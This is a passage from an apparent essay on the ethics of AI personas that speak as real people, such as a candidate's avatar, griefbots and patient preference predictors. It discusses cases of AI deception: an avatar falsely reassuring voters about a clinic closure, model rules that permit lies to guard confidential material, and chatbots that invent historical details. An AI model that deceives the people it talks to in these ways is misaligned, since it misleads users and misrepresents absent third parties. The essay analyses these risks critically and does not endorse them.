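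A man with dementia may read and understand a notice that he is talking to an AI, then ten minutes later believe he is talking to his daughter. He is deceived even though the sponsor told him the truth. Repeating the notice might help, or it might distress him each time. If he can't remember that he is talking to an AI, no wording of the notice can make "I'll visit on Sunday" a performance rather than a deception.

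Newly bereaved people are different, because most of them know exactly what a griefbot is. But knowing this may do little to weaken the effect of a familiar voice, and some of them don't want it to. A widow who asks her husband's persona whether he forgave her for a quarrel knows she is talking to software, but she may still think about the answer for years. The persona can report anything he wrote about the quarrel. If he wrote nothing about it, "I forgave you" is an invention about something that matters enormously to her, and she can't correct it.

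The convention also does not excuse dishonesty in factual claims that people act on, however alert the listener is. An employee who asks an executive's persona whether the Leeds office will stay open, and then signs a lease there, is relying on the answer, not playing a game.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Most sponsors build on someone else's model, so the model makers' rules matter. Anthropic's are the stricter on honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies and technically true statements meant to create a false impression. These norms apply to sincere assertions, so roleplay that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. An operator building on the model may give Claude a persona with another name and personality, and may tell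 it to withhold information. The operator may not have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their own interests.

Askell and colleagues mainly have in mind AI personas such as a branded shopping assistant. A persona of a real person fits their account awkwardly, because the operator sets up the roleplay before the user joins it. The natural reading is that the performance is acceptable as long as the user understands it is a performance, and that claims about the real person are still sincere assertions.

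OpenAI gives developers more freedom. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models not to mislead users, developers or third parties, including by deliberately withholding something that would materially change a user's understanding. But developers can override this default with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company tells its bot Fred, which runs on GPT-4, to deflect questions about the underlying model. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI notes that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies, which leaves the matter to its enforcement staff. Developers can also override the default that a model shouldn't pretend to be human.

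OpenAI's rules on confidential information rank the possible responses to someone who probes for a secret, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the secret. The model may lie only to protect material that somebody has explicitly marked as confidential, and only as a last resort, for instance when refusing would give the secret away. The rules were written with people who try to trick the model in mind, but they are the reverse of the lawyers' Rule 4.1, under which confidentiality never excuses a false statement.

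Oddly, OpenAI's rules protect users' welfare more firmly than their beliefs. Developers cannot override the section "Respect real-world ties", which bars a model from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones. A model may not tell a lonely user that it sees him in a way his friends never could, even if a celebrity has approved the line. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, although that commitment covers its own aims and not a sponsor's.

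OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its announcements describe new material on teenagers, on questions with false premises and on being clear about a model's limits, but don't mention any change to the developer's power to override honesty. Models also don't always follow the document. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent. Those scores cover every kind of behaviour in the document, so the score for honesty alone could be higher or lower.

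OpenAI's usage policies bind the customer, not the model. The version it adopted in October 2025 prohibits political campaigning and using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A candidate's consent would satisfy the rule on likeness but not the one on campaigning. OpenAI had already suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, in January 2024.

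In practice, the represented person's position may be even weaker than her lack of a rank in these schemes suggests. Under the Model Spec, quoted text and search results carry no authority as instructions unless someone higher up delegates it to them, and a persona's builder typically supplies her emails, memos and interviews as text of this kind. If one of her memos contains the line "never tell people the clinic is safe", the model should treat it as information about her, but treat the manager's line in the developer's instructions as an order. She has some protection as a third party, because OpenAI lists inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the errors it wants models to avoid, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat people outside its chain of principals decently. But a rule against deceiving the people a model talks to does little to protect someone who isn't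 in the conversation.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. The provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person (Article 50(1)). Anyone who deploys a system that produces a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though evidently artistic or satirical works need only a less obtrusive notice (Article 50(4)). The disclosure must be clear and must be made no later than a person's first encounter with the system. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

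For a text-only persona, the duty therefore falls on the provider, which may be a vendor such as Delphi or a campaign that built its own system. If the persona has a cloned voice or face, the campaign that deploys it has a duty too. The exception for obvious cases should rarely help either of them, because the better a persona imitates someone, the less obvious it is that the persona is an AI.

Under the Act's recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), providers should take account of age and disability where a system is meant for such groups. Otherwise the law is written for an ordinary adult who reads a notice once and remembers it, so a fully compliant persona could still deceive the man with dementia. Article 50 also doesn't require the answers to be true or the sponsor to reveal who wrote the instructions. Article 5 goes further by banning manipulative or deceptive techniques,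 and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, where they distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This is a version of the duty not to exploit trust, but its threshold is high, and a coach's double that was slightly pushy would fall well below it.

### Partisans and falsehoods

Defenders of the agency view reasonably object that a candidate's avatar shouldn't have to meet a standard that the rest of the campaign ignores. Nobody expects a candidate's spokesperson to be neutral. Voters know whose website they are on and adjust for it, as they do with leaflets and advertisements.

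People can adjust for a persona's bias if they know whom it works for, but they can't adjust for false statements. A voter who knows that an avatar works for the candidate can guess that it will mention the new library and skip the overspend, and he can read the local paper to fill in the gap. If the avatar lies about what the candidate intends, he can't correct for that, because he doesn't know which statements are false or in which direction. So a persona may take sides openly, which it can do without saying anything false. OpenAI explicitly lets a developer have a model argue one side of a political question, and a persona that had to present its opponent's case fairly would not act much like a candidate.

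Human politicians often fall short of this standard, but that is a poor reason to automate their lapses. An avatar could also mislead far more people at once. A candidate who tells one street that the clinic will stay and another that it will go risks being found out if the residents talk to each other. An avatar could privately tell ten thousand people what each of them hoped to hear, all on the same evening.

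### What the voter should hear about the clinic

In the clinic example, the audience-first view and the agency view both rule out saying "the clinic is safe". The audience-first view also rules out the warm reply about families if that is all the voter gets. Anthropic's rule against misleading people with technically true statements covers this reply almost exactly.

The two views differ more over the answer "the clinic's future is under review". On the agency view, that answer was enough. Someone who puts the audience first asks what the voter is likely to believe afterwards. If he comes away thinking that she has no leaning, the answer has misled him, and under OpenAI's default the deliberate omission counts as a kind of lie. The avatar can fix this without disclosing the memo by telling him that the matter is under review, that closure is one of the options, and that it doesn't discuss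 which way she leans on undecided questions. He then knows what he hasn't been told and can ask her about it at a public meeting.

The avatar can treat the manager's instruction as advice about tone. The instruction wouldn't permit a false answer under OpenAI's rules, because only an explicit instruction overrides the default of honesty, and "reassure voters" isn't an instruction to lie. The campaign could write an explicit instruction to lie. It could also mark the memo as strictly confidential, in which case the avatar might eventually give a false "no" to a voter who kept asking yes-or-no questions. On the audience-first view, the campaign should do neither.

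Suppose the voter adds that his mother has dialysis at the clinic three times a week, and that he is about to move her to a flat across the road. He is now deciding where she will live as well as how to vote. The avatar should tell him plainly that he shouldn't count on the clinic staying open, even though the candidate may lose his vote. This is true whatever the candidate eventually decides about the clinic.

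## The view that the persona owes an accurate portrait

An avatar serves the candidate when it guards her memo and the voter when it warns him about his mother's flat. On a third view, a persona should answer as the person it represents would, even if the answer loses her votes or disappoints the listener.

The argument for this view is that people consult a persona to learn what the real person thinks. Allaire's employees could get sensible management advice from any chatbot, but they ask his persona because they want his opinion. An answer polished for his benefit or softened for theirs doesn't give them that. The view also has a practical advantage, because researchers can test a living person's persona by putting the same questions to both.

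### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about how to make decisions for someone else. When a patient in a coma may need dialysis, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, to decide. Under the "substituted judgment" standard, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. Under the "best interests" standard, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient, which on one influential reading means what a reasonable person would want. The standards conflict when a devout Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion, because a reasonable person would probably want to live, but this patient would have refused. Phillips and Wendler (2014) explain that commentators recommend substituted judgment to respect the autonomy of people who can no longer decide for themselves. On the portrait view, people represented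 by software are owed the same respect.

Relatives often mispredict a patient's wishes. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than others, nor did those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists studies in which agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. One of them, from 1994, found that predictions were more accurate when there had been prior discussion, but *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, concludes from the wider literature that planning doesn't easily improve accuracy.

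Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict. In a 2013 paper also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices for hypothetical strokes. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted correctly for 192 of 200 patients. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right more often. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.18.

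Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, deliberately tried something similar, with a rule that used no information about individual patients. It predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates facing the same scenarios.

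A persona can score well in the same way. An avatar that gave the party line on every question would match most candidates most of the time, but it would fail on exactly the questions where this candidate differs from her party. A fair test has to include those questions. (Experiments on language-model personas face the same difficulty.)

### The personalised patient preference predictor

The 2007 rule led to proposals for a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to estimate a patient's wishes from her age, sex and other characteristics. Critics objected that statistics about similar people are not her own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient, such as emails,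 health records and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision (for instance, how much to involve her family), and how sure she would be.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype that used other machine-learning methods and the survey answers of 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, roughly the same as that of relatives. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early version of a P4. These figures cannot measure how well a predictor matches what an unconscious patient wants now, since nobody can ask her.

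Georg Starke had previously criticised the P4 in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024), which argued that such digital twins do not respect autonomy, because respect requires understanding a patient's reasons and applying them. Earp and colleagues think this holds software to a higher standard than people. If a daughter reports a wish her father expressed last month, doctors will act on it even if she has no idea why he has it. This is a good reply if the patient has stated a preference. If he hasn't, somebody must apply his reasons to a new situation, and a daughter who has misunderstood them may well apply them wrongly.

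*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) recounts a more basic objection from the ethicist Annoni, who holds that autonomy consists in acts of self-determination, so even a correct prediction isn't a decision the patient has made. This seems right, and it applies to personas of the living too. If an avatar correctly predicts that the candidate would promise to build a new library if a voter pressed her, she still hasn't promised it. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that a close imitation makes recipients more likely to mistake its output for the person's endorsement of something she has never considered.

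Marchegiani argues that if a patient's messages contain a clear statement about life support, software can find it and show it to the family, so a model doesn't need to paraphrase it. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with general patterns from its training, perhaps in the patient's own style. The family can't tell whether the answer came from the patient's messages or from those patterns. Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that quotes the patient's statements for and against a treatment, with dates and sources, and leaves the decision to the family and doctors.

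The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because evidence can be personal without being explicit. A candidate who has voted to merge libraries and fire stations may never have mentioned the clinic, but her votes give some reason to expect she would close it. The point about style is harder to answer. A hospital could have the P4 present its predictions in neutral language, as Marchegiani suggests, but a persona's sponsor is paying for it to sound like the person.

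### Five things a portrait could match

"What would she say?" can mean several things. A persona could match what the person has said, what she would say in public, what she believes, what she would decide on reflection, or what she would want the persona to say. These give different answers in the clinic example. *What the patient would have decided* (Broström et al., 2007) makes a similar complaint about substituted judgment. It argues that the standard gives surrogates little guidance because it doesn't specify how competent the imagined patient should be.

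A persona limited to what she has said would quote her public statement, ideally with its date. This standard is the easiest to check, and Marchegiani's search tool would be enough to meet it. But the memo also contains her words, so somebody still has to decide which of her words the persona should use.

The candidate would say different things in public to different audiences. Marchegiani imagines a woman, Alice, who tells her family that withdrawing life support is a sin, as her church teaches, but tells a close friend that she has begun to doubt it. The candidate may likewise be franker with nurses than with a hall full of voters. If she usually avoids hard questions in public, a faithful avatar will avoid them too. And if she would lie to the voter and say the clinic is safe, a faithful avatar would tell him the same lie. The agency and audience-first views both forbid this, but the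 portrait view forbids it only if a separate rule of honesty is added.

If the avatar should portray what she believes, it should tell the voter that she leans towards closing the clinic but hasn't decided. Her indecision matters as much as her leaning. Earp and colleagues point out that language models can sound equally confident whether or not they have good grounds, so an avatar could easily present her leaning as a plan. Beliefs are also hard to infer from an archive, because people write most things with a reader in mind.

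On reflection, the candidate might reach yet another decision, perhaps to keep the clinic open once she had seen how far dialysis patients would have to travel. The philosopher Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, chose the patient's values. They don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug just because a patient's morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. But a P4 is used when a decision can't wait and the patient can't make it. The candidate is only busy, so an avatar that announced what she would decide on reflection would be making up her mind for her in front of voters.

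Finally, she may want the avatar to say something that matches none of these, such as "please ask my office". People have preferences about how others represent them and about the subject itself, which is why the P4 would predict both. Saying what she would want said is close to following her instructions, but it also covers questions they don't mention, and it can conflict with what her manager has written. The manager's instruction fails this test if she would be appalled to find the avatar reassuring people about a clinic she may close.

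For a living person, the sensible course is to rely on her recorded statements and admit when they don't answer a question. The avatar could tell the voter, "I've said the clinic's future is under review, and I haven't said publicly which way I lean." Both statements are true of the candidate, and the voter can tell where her public record ends. If he presses, the campaign can ask her.

### Secrets, old opinions and flattering versions

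An accurate portrait can expose secrets. Marchegiani notes that a search for a patient's medical wishes could turn up her sexual orientation or an affair, and that quoting her messages word for word makes the exposure worse. A defender of the portrait view can answer that a portrait needn't include everything. Discretion is part of a person's character, so a persona that reveals what she has kept secret for 20 years is a poor likeness of her. Earp and colleagues would let people choose in advance which kinds of data a model may use.

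Leaving a secret out of the avatar's data doesn't fully protect it, because the model may be able to infer it. If the campaign removes the memo, an avatar with ten years of the candidate's budget votes may still guess that she leans towards closure. Voters can't tell a guess from a leak, and a correct guess harms the candidate about as much. So the avatar needs a rule about which subjects it may speculate on, whatever is in its archive. That rule is based on the candidate's right to confidentiality, which is not part of the portrait view.

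A portrait can also present opinions someone has outgrown as her current ones. In Alice's case, the messages that repeat her church's teaching far outnumber the recent ones in which she doubts it, so Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the teaching. Earp and colleagues propose giving some material more weight in training and honouring requests to leave out material such as social media posts from more than a decade ago. Neither measure would help Alice much, because she expresses both views in private conversations, some of them at around the same time.

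In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues add that relatives also work from fixed memories of old conversations, and that a model could include material from the past few weeks. The comparison with relatives is fair, but a son who remembers his mother's views from 2015 usually knows they are old. Frequent updating brings a different risk. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a twin that infers its owner prefers conciliatory language and rewrites her messages accordingly. The rewritten messages change how her coworkers see her and become training data for the next version, so the portrait gradually comes to reflect the twin's own earlier output.

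Some people's past views deserve more weight than others'. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, discuss the philosopher Brudney's comparison of a lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness with a recent, half-hearted convert who has already belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a transfusion if asked, but Brudney thinks a prediction of refusal should carry much less weight for the convert, whose values have been less stable and less considered. A persona could likewise be more tentative about passing enthusiasms than about commitments the person has kept for decades. A living person can also correct their persona, but a persona of someone who has died can only show them as they were up to a certain date, which it should state.

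The objection about flattery is different because the person herself may not want an accurate portrait. A singer might authorise a persona that is wittier and more patient than she is. People also present flattering versions of themselves without AI. Critics of the P4 complain that social media posts show a curated self. Earp and colleagues reply that patients also polish their answers when they plan their care, for instance by emphasising family or religious values and understating their wish for personal freedom.

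The singer is entitled to present herself favourably, and a persona without her temper misleads few people about anything important. But if it tells fans that she has always paid her band fairly when she hasn't, it misleads them about her conduct, even with her permission. The reflective target gives some support to a mildly idealised persona, since she might sincerely endorse the patience she often fails to show. The sponsor should then describe it as a version she approved, not as the singer as she really is. Some audiences, particularly bereaved people who want comfort, would prefer the idealised version anyway.

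People who speak for others don't always accept that accuracy should decide the matter. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. A recurring theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Patients may see it differently. Earp and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.8 per cent still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. A sponsor who commissions a persona of someone else should similarly expect to want more control than that person would grant.

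### Doing the job well or doing it as she would

An accurate portrait includes the person's mistakes. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office work, distinguishes professional competence, or the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. Two analysts can read the same records and recommend different forecasts because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may be professionally sound, but an AI twin of one analyst should produce only hers. If she makes a mistake, a faithful twin may repeat it. Xu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to score agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work. They also suggest comparing the twin with an ordinary professional agent that knows her preferences, to find out whether the twin has captured her judgment or only those preferences.

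Sponsors have an incentive to blur this distinction. Suppose an executive coach has always told clients to dismiss weak performers within a month, and a new employment law makes that advice risky. A double that copies her will give the old advice. If the vendor quietly substitutes better advice, clients are safer but believe the coach recommended something she has never considered. The double could instead give her usual advice, followed by a clearly separate notice from the vendor that the law has changed and she hasn't yet reviewed her answer.

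## The view that no single party comes first, and the case for refusing some personas

The vendor's separate notice means nobody has to decide whether the coach or her clients matter more. Some ethicists would approach every persona this way, looking at the setting and asking who could get hurt and how badly, rather than ranking the parties in a fixed order. They also accept that some personas shouldn't run at all.

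### Five conditions for a permissible persona

In 2024 the ethicists John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle", meant to be acceptable to people with very different moral theories. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) breaks it into five conditions: consent, some positive value, transparency, mitigation of harm, and a setting that doesn't call for the real person's presence. Under the principle, people may create and use a persona that meets all five.

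To consent, the represented person must know who is copying her and why, and must be able to try the persona before its release so that she can veto it. She can withdraw later, and the sponsor has to ask again before changing the persona's form or use. A campaign with a text chatbot of its candidate, for example, would need her agreement again before adding a phone line that uses her cloned voice. It is less clear whether a new line in the prompt counts as a new use, and Danaher and Nyholm accept that the boundary is fuzzy.

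The requirement of positive value excludes very little. Someone who builds a copy of himself to chat with at night for amusement meets the requirement. A fraudster's profit doesn't count, because the value has to be one that other people could endorse.

Transparency means that people who talk to the persona know what it is, and Danaher and Nyholm would rather remind them too often than too rarely. They would also prevent someone with dementia from talking to a copy of himself if he can't grasp the difference. The same reasoning seems to apply to the man with dementia who mistakes a persona for his daughter.

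Danaher and Nyholm expect mitigation of harm to be the hardest condition to meet. A biological copy of a person could be locked up, but files are easy to copy and hard to destroy, so a sponsor can lose control of a persona for good. By default, they make whoever has the most control over the persona's effects responsible for limiting harm, though sometimes the responsibility falls to whoever benefits most or can best afford it. The responsible party would usually be the campaign for an avatar's answers, and probably the vendor for a leaked voice model.

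The condition about presence covers occasions when a stand-in is not acceptable. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a man who is too busy to talk to his wife in the evenings and has his digital copy do it, when she wanted his attention and not just a conversation. They accept that such expectations vary between cultures. Hiring mourners for a parent's funeral would look callous in some places, but in ancient Rome it showed respect, and in Taiwan it still does.

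Danaher and Nyholm claim that meeting all five conditions is sufficient for a persona to be permissible, but they do not claim that it is necessary. Their principle alone therefore cannot show that a persona is impermissible. They blur this point somewhat by suggesting that a persona becomes less permissible the further it falls short, which counts each unmet condition against it. They also warn that a permissible persona may still be a bad idea.

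### The 2026 consensus framework

Nyholm and Kozlovski co-wrote *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, published in July 2026, with 21 others. Its preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), traces the paper to a meeting of experts in Singapore on 4 and 5 September 2025. The preprint's subtitle refers to "an international ethical consensus", while the published subtitle has the more modest "towards an international consensus".

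The two-tier framework rests on considerations of harm and proportionality, supported by four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value depends on the domain, so authenticity might count for more in a memorial than in a comedy show. Hurshman and colleagues regard personas as tools for particular contexts rather than a general-purpose technology. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, similarly argue for a variety of designs. Members of the public seem to take a similar view. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, a qualitative study, participants judged griefbots by their timing, purpose and users rather than simply accepting or rejecting them.

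Information permission is plausibly needed from more people than the person the persona speaks as. Wellyanto and colleagues draw on Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", according to which someone who sends a message under the norms of a private conversation hasn't consented to its use in a setting with different rules. Suppose the candidate's memo about the clinic quotes an email in which the clinic's director says two nurses are about to resign. The candidate can consent to putting her own memo in the avatar's prompt, but she can't consent on the director's behalf. Wellyanto and colleagues propose building consent controls into messaging platforms, which could notify the other party, honour a refusal and revoke access later.

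Appropriate access presumably concerns who may talk to a persona. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) recommends limiting the audience for personas of the dead, and the same limit suits personas of some living people. For example, an executive's double that draws on internal messages should be available only within the company.

A framework based on harm has trouble explaining wrongs that harm nobody. Kirkpatrick et al. (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argue that a deepfake can be wrong without causing harm if it usurps someone's authority over her own identity. A sanctioned persona can do this too. If the campaign manager, without asking the candidate, has her avatar wish a donor happy birthday in her voice, everyone may be pleased, but the candidate could fairly object that the decision was hers to make. Danaher and Nyholm can explain her objection easily, because their principle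 makes consent a separate condition. Hurshman and colleagues would have to count her loss of control as a harm or rely on one of the supporting values.

### Whom to favour once the avatar is running

Suppose the avatar in the clinic example is clearly labelled, the candidate has tried it and agreed to it, and voters find it useful. Policy questions don't usually require a candidate in person, so what remains is mostly whether harms are mitigated. Deception is on Danaher and Nyholm's list of harms, so an avatar that told voters the clinic was safe would fail. But a bare "under review" and the fuller reply that closure is one of the options could both pass, and the candidate's and voter's interests diverge over which to give. The principle can settle whether the avatar may run, and it excludes the worst answers, but it doesn't settle whom to favour when choosing among the rest.

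Proportionality helps a little more because it makes the answer depend on what is at stake. A voter who is only curious loses little if the avatar keeps the candidate's leaning confidential. The voter who is about to move his mother near the clinic could lose far more without a warning than the candidate would lose if the avatar gave one. The audience-first view also required a warning, but under proportionality the warning depends on someone weighing the two losses correctly. In practice the campaign, which wants to win, would weigh them in advance, for questions it hasn't seen. Without a fixed rule against falsehood, the view that no party comes first could easily end up favoring whoever writes the prompt.

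Treating personas as tools for particular contexts also suggests narrowing what the avatar does. The campaign could restrict it to settled policies and event dates, and have it refer questions about anything undecided to the office. Voters would find it duller, but the conflict would arise much less often.

### Dennett on counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett would have gone much further. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw creating them or passing them along. By counterfeit people he meant any AI that can pass for a person online, whether or not it copies someone real. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, he favoured the harshest morally permissible punishments, which for him excluded death.

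Dennett's argument is as much about democracy as about fraud. In a passage reproduced in Wadler's *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he reasons that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He argues that counterfeit people distract and confuse us and exploit our fears, which lets the powerful companies and governments behind them control us by controlling our attention.

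A sanctioned, labelled persona partly escapes this objection because the label makes it less of a counterfeit. But labels can be removed. If a voter crops the notice out of a recording of the avatar and forwards it, the next listener may mistake the avatar for the candidate. A label also doesn't stop anyone from exploiting people's fears and anxieties, since a lonely fan can know that a singer's persona is software and still spend his rent money on it.

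Danaher and Nyholm think that if personas can meet their five conditions in practice, this partly discredits Dennett's opposition. Their example is DigiDan, a language model that researchers built to write like Dennett, with his explicit consent. Kozlovski and Makhortykh explain that the researchers wanted to see how well experts on his work could tell its text from his. DigiDan is a good counterexample to a total ban, but it does little to answer the worry about democracy, which concerns the combined effect of many such systems. Even if every avatar in an election met the five conditions, voters could still come to distrust any message with a candidate's face on it. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that Dennett's experience with DigiDan may have contributed to his unease.

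### Whether copies cheapen relationships

Another objection is that copying people makes them less valuable by making them less scarce. Danaher and Nyholm's *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024) examines this objection and distinguishes instrumental scarcity (a person can serve only so many purposes at once) from intrinsic scarcity (there is only one of her). A persona might let her serve more purposes, but there would still be only one of her.

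Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, add the idea of "relational scarcity", meaning the limits on how many meaningful relationships a person can maintain and how deep they can be. They argue that copies directly ease only the limit on numbers. If a man's copy chats with his close friend Eve, neither friend gets what made the friendship valuable in itself, because he didn't experience the conversation and she wasn't talking to him. Eve may still get some advice or a good joke. Voinea and colleagues don't claim that copies make relationships less valuable, since close relationships could even gain if copies took over routine contacts and left people more time for their friends.

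Sweeney comes closer to that claim in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, arguing that avatars can't make humans less scarce but can undermine the value of human uniqueness. In *There is No Scarcity Problem*, Lundgren (2024) finds no support for the thesis that copies make the real person less valuable. Nyholm (2024) replies to Lundgren and to Voinea and colleagues in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, and says the original question was about people both as unique individuals and as scarce resources.

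These arguments are conceptual, but the effects they describe are partly an empirical matter. Jeremy Allaire's persona may give him more time for the people he cares about, or he may just fill that time with more meetings. His diary would be better evidence of this than any definition of scarcity. Until someone has studied how a fair number of people with personas spend their time, the concern that a persona devalues something by making it less scarce seems too uncertain a reason to refuse one.

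### Acts that need the person

The case for refusal is stronger for particular acts. Suppose the candidate, as a councillor, once mislaid a family's application for emergency housing, and her avatar now tells them "I'm sorry". She hasn't apologised, even if she would on meeting them, and she may not know that the conversation took place. The family wanted her to face what she had done. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* points out that a simulated person is absent from the encounters other people have with the simulation. Its argument is mainly about people who never agreed to be simulated, but the candidate is just as absent even though she gave permission.

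She could let a speechwriter help with the wording and then deliver the apology herself, though even that help can offend. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe a Google advertisement from the 2024 Olympics in which a father asks the company's chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Google withdrew it after a backlash from people who thought a fan letter should be personal.

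Voting also needs the person, because an election counts people's choices. As with the library promise, even a correct prediction of a choice is not a choice. Testimony is harder to judge, because the witness may no longer be alive to give it.

### Testimony from Holocaust survivors

In the Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony project, software already matches a visitor's question to the closest clip from a filmed interview with a survivor. Eva Kor, who survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz, gave her interview in 2016 and died in 2019. If no clip fits, visitors see her ask them to rephrase the question or say she has no comment. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider a more ambitious version, in which a model rephrases a survivor's testimony and answers questions the testimony never covered, using a synthetic voice and AI-generated video.

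Kor would be difficult to copy. In 1995, by the ruins of the gas chambers, she signed a document forgiving all Nazis in her own name, and other survivors still find her decision controversial. Because AI systems tend to reproduce the dominant patterns in their training data, a persona of her might play down forgiveness in favour of more common views, but one that spoke only of forgiveness would be a caricature. If a student asked it about the Rwandan genocide, almost any opinion it gave could be one she never held.

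Kozlovski and Makhortykh conclude that such a persona could meet three of the five conditions. It could help students engage with survivors' stories after the last survivors have died, and museum visitors would know they were talking to a machine, although they would also need to know which answers came from the testimony. On presence, Kozlovski and Makhortykh acknowledge the argument that only a witness can testify, but reply that it is becoming theoretical as the survivors die. But the death of the last witness doesn't turn a simulation into testimony, and museums will still have the recordings, so the persona has to be better than a recording.

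Consent is a harder problem. Elderly survivors may not fully understand the technology, or may be so eager to have their stories heard that they give little thought to the risks. Even a survivor who understood it perfectly couldn't know what a generative model would later say as her, so it's unclear what she would be agreeing to. It's also unclear who could consent for survivors who have died.

The risks are hard to reduce, mainly because models make things up. An Anne Frank chatbot made for schools steered a user away from blaming anyone for her death, and a Heinrich Himmler chatbot expressed regret for his "terrible acts". If a survivor's persona made up a detail, it would mislead the student who heard it, and Holocaust deniers could use the error, once exposed, as an excuse to dismiss real testimony. Much of that damage would fall on other survivors and their families, who had no say in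 the persona.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest several safeguards. The persona could use "I" freely only when quoting the survivor, and preface anything else it says with a disclaimer. Trained guides could review the conversation with students afterwards and check doubtful claims. To discourage attachment, the designers could stop the persona from asking questions or remembering earlier conversations. As Kozlovski and Makhortykh admit, many of these measures make the experience less immersive, and immersion was a major reason for using generative AI. With all of them in place, the persona would be fairly similar to the existing clips.

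They reach no definitive verdict and want museums and educators to keep experimenting. Still, the problems they describe are a good reason to refuse to generate new first-person memories. Invented memories don't help a survivor who wanted people to believe her, and students can't learn from them what happened to her. A model could instead help find the right clip for a badly worded question. If a visitor asks about something the survivor never discussed, a museum guide or a chatbot that doesn't speak as her can answer.

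## How faithfully AI personas reproduce particular people

Fidelity is how closely a persona's words or choices match those of the person it represents. A survivor's persona lacks fidelity when it invents an opinion, for example. Every view of what a persona owes people assumes some fidelity. A candidate can't trust an avatar to keep to her position if it gets that position wrong, and the avatar can misinform voters about her even if it never says anything it "knows" to be false.

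Researchers test whether a persona sounds like a particular person, with the same vocabulary, jokes and punctuation, and whether it predicts that person's views and choices. A high score on one test is weak evidence of a high score on the other, so it matters which one a study used.

### Picking out the real Dennett

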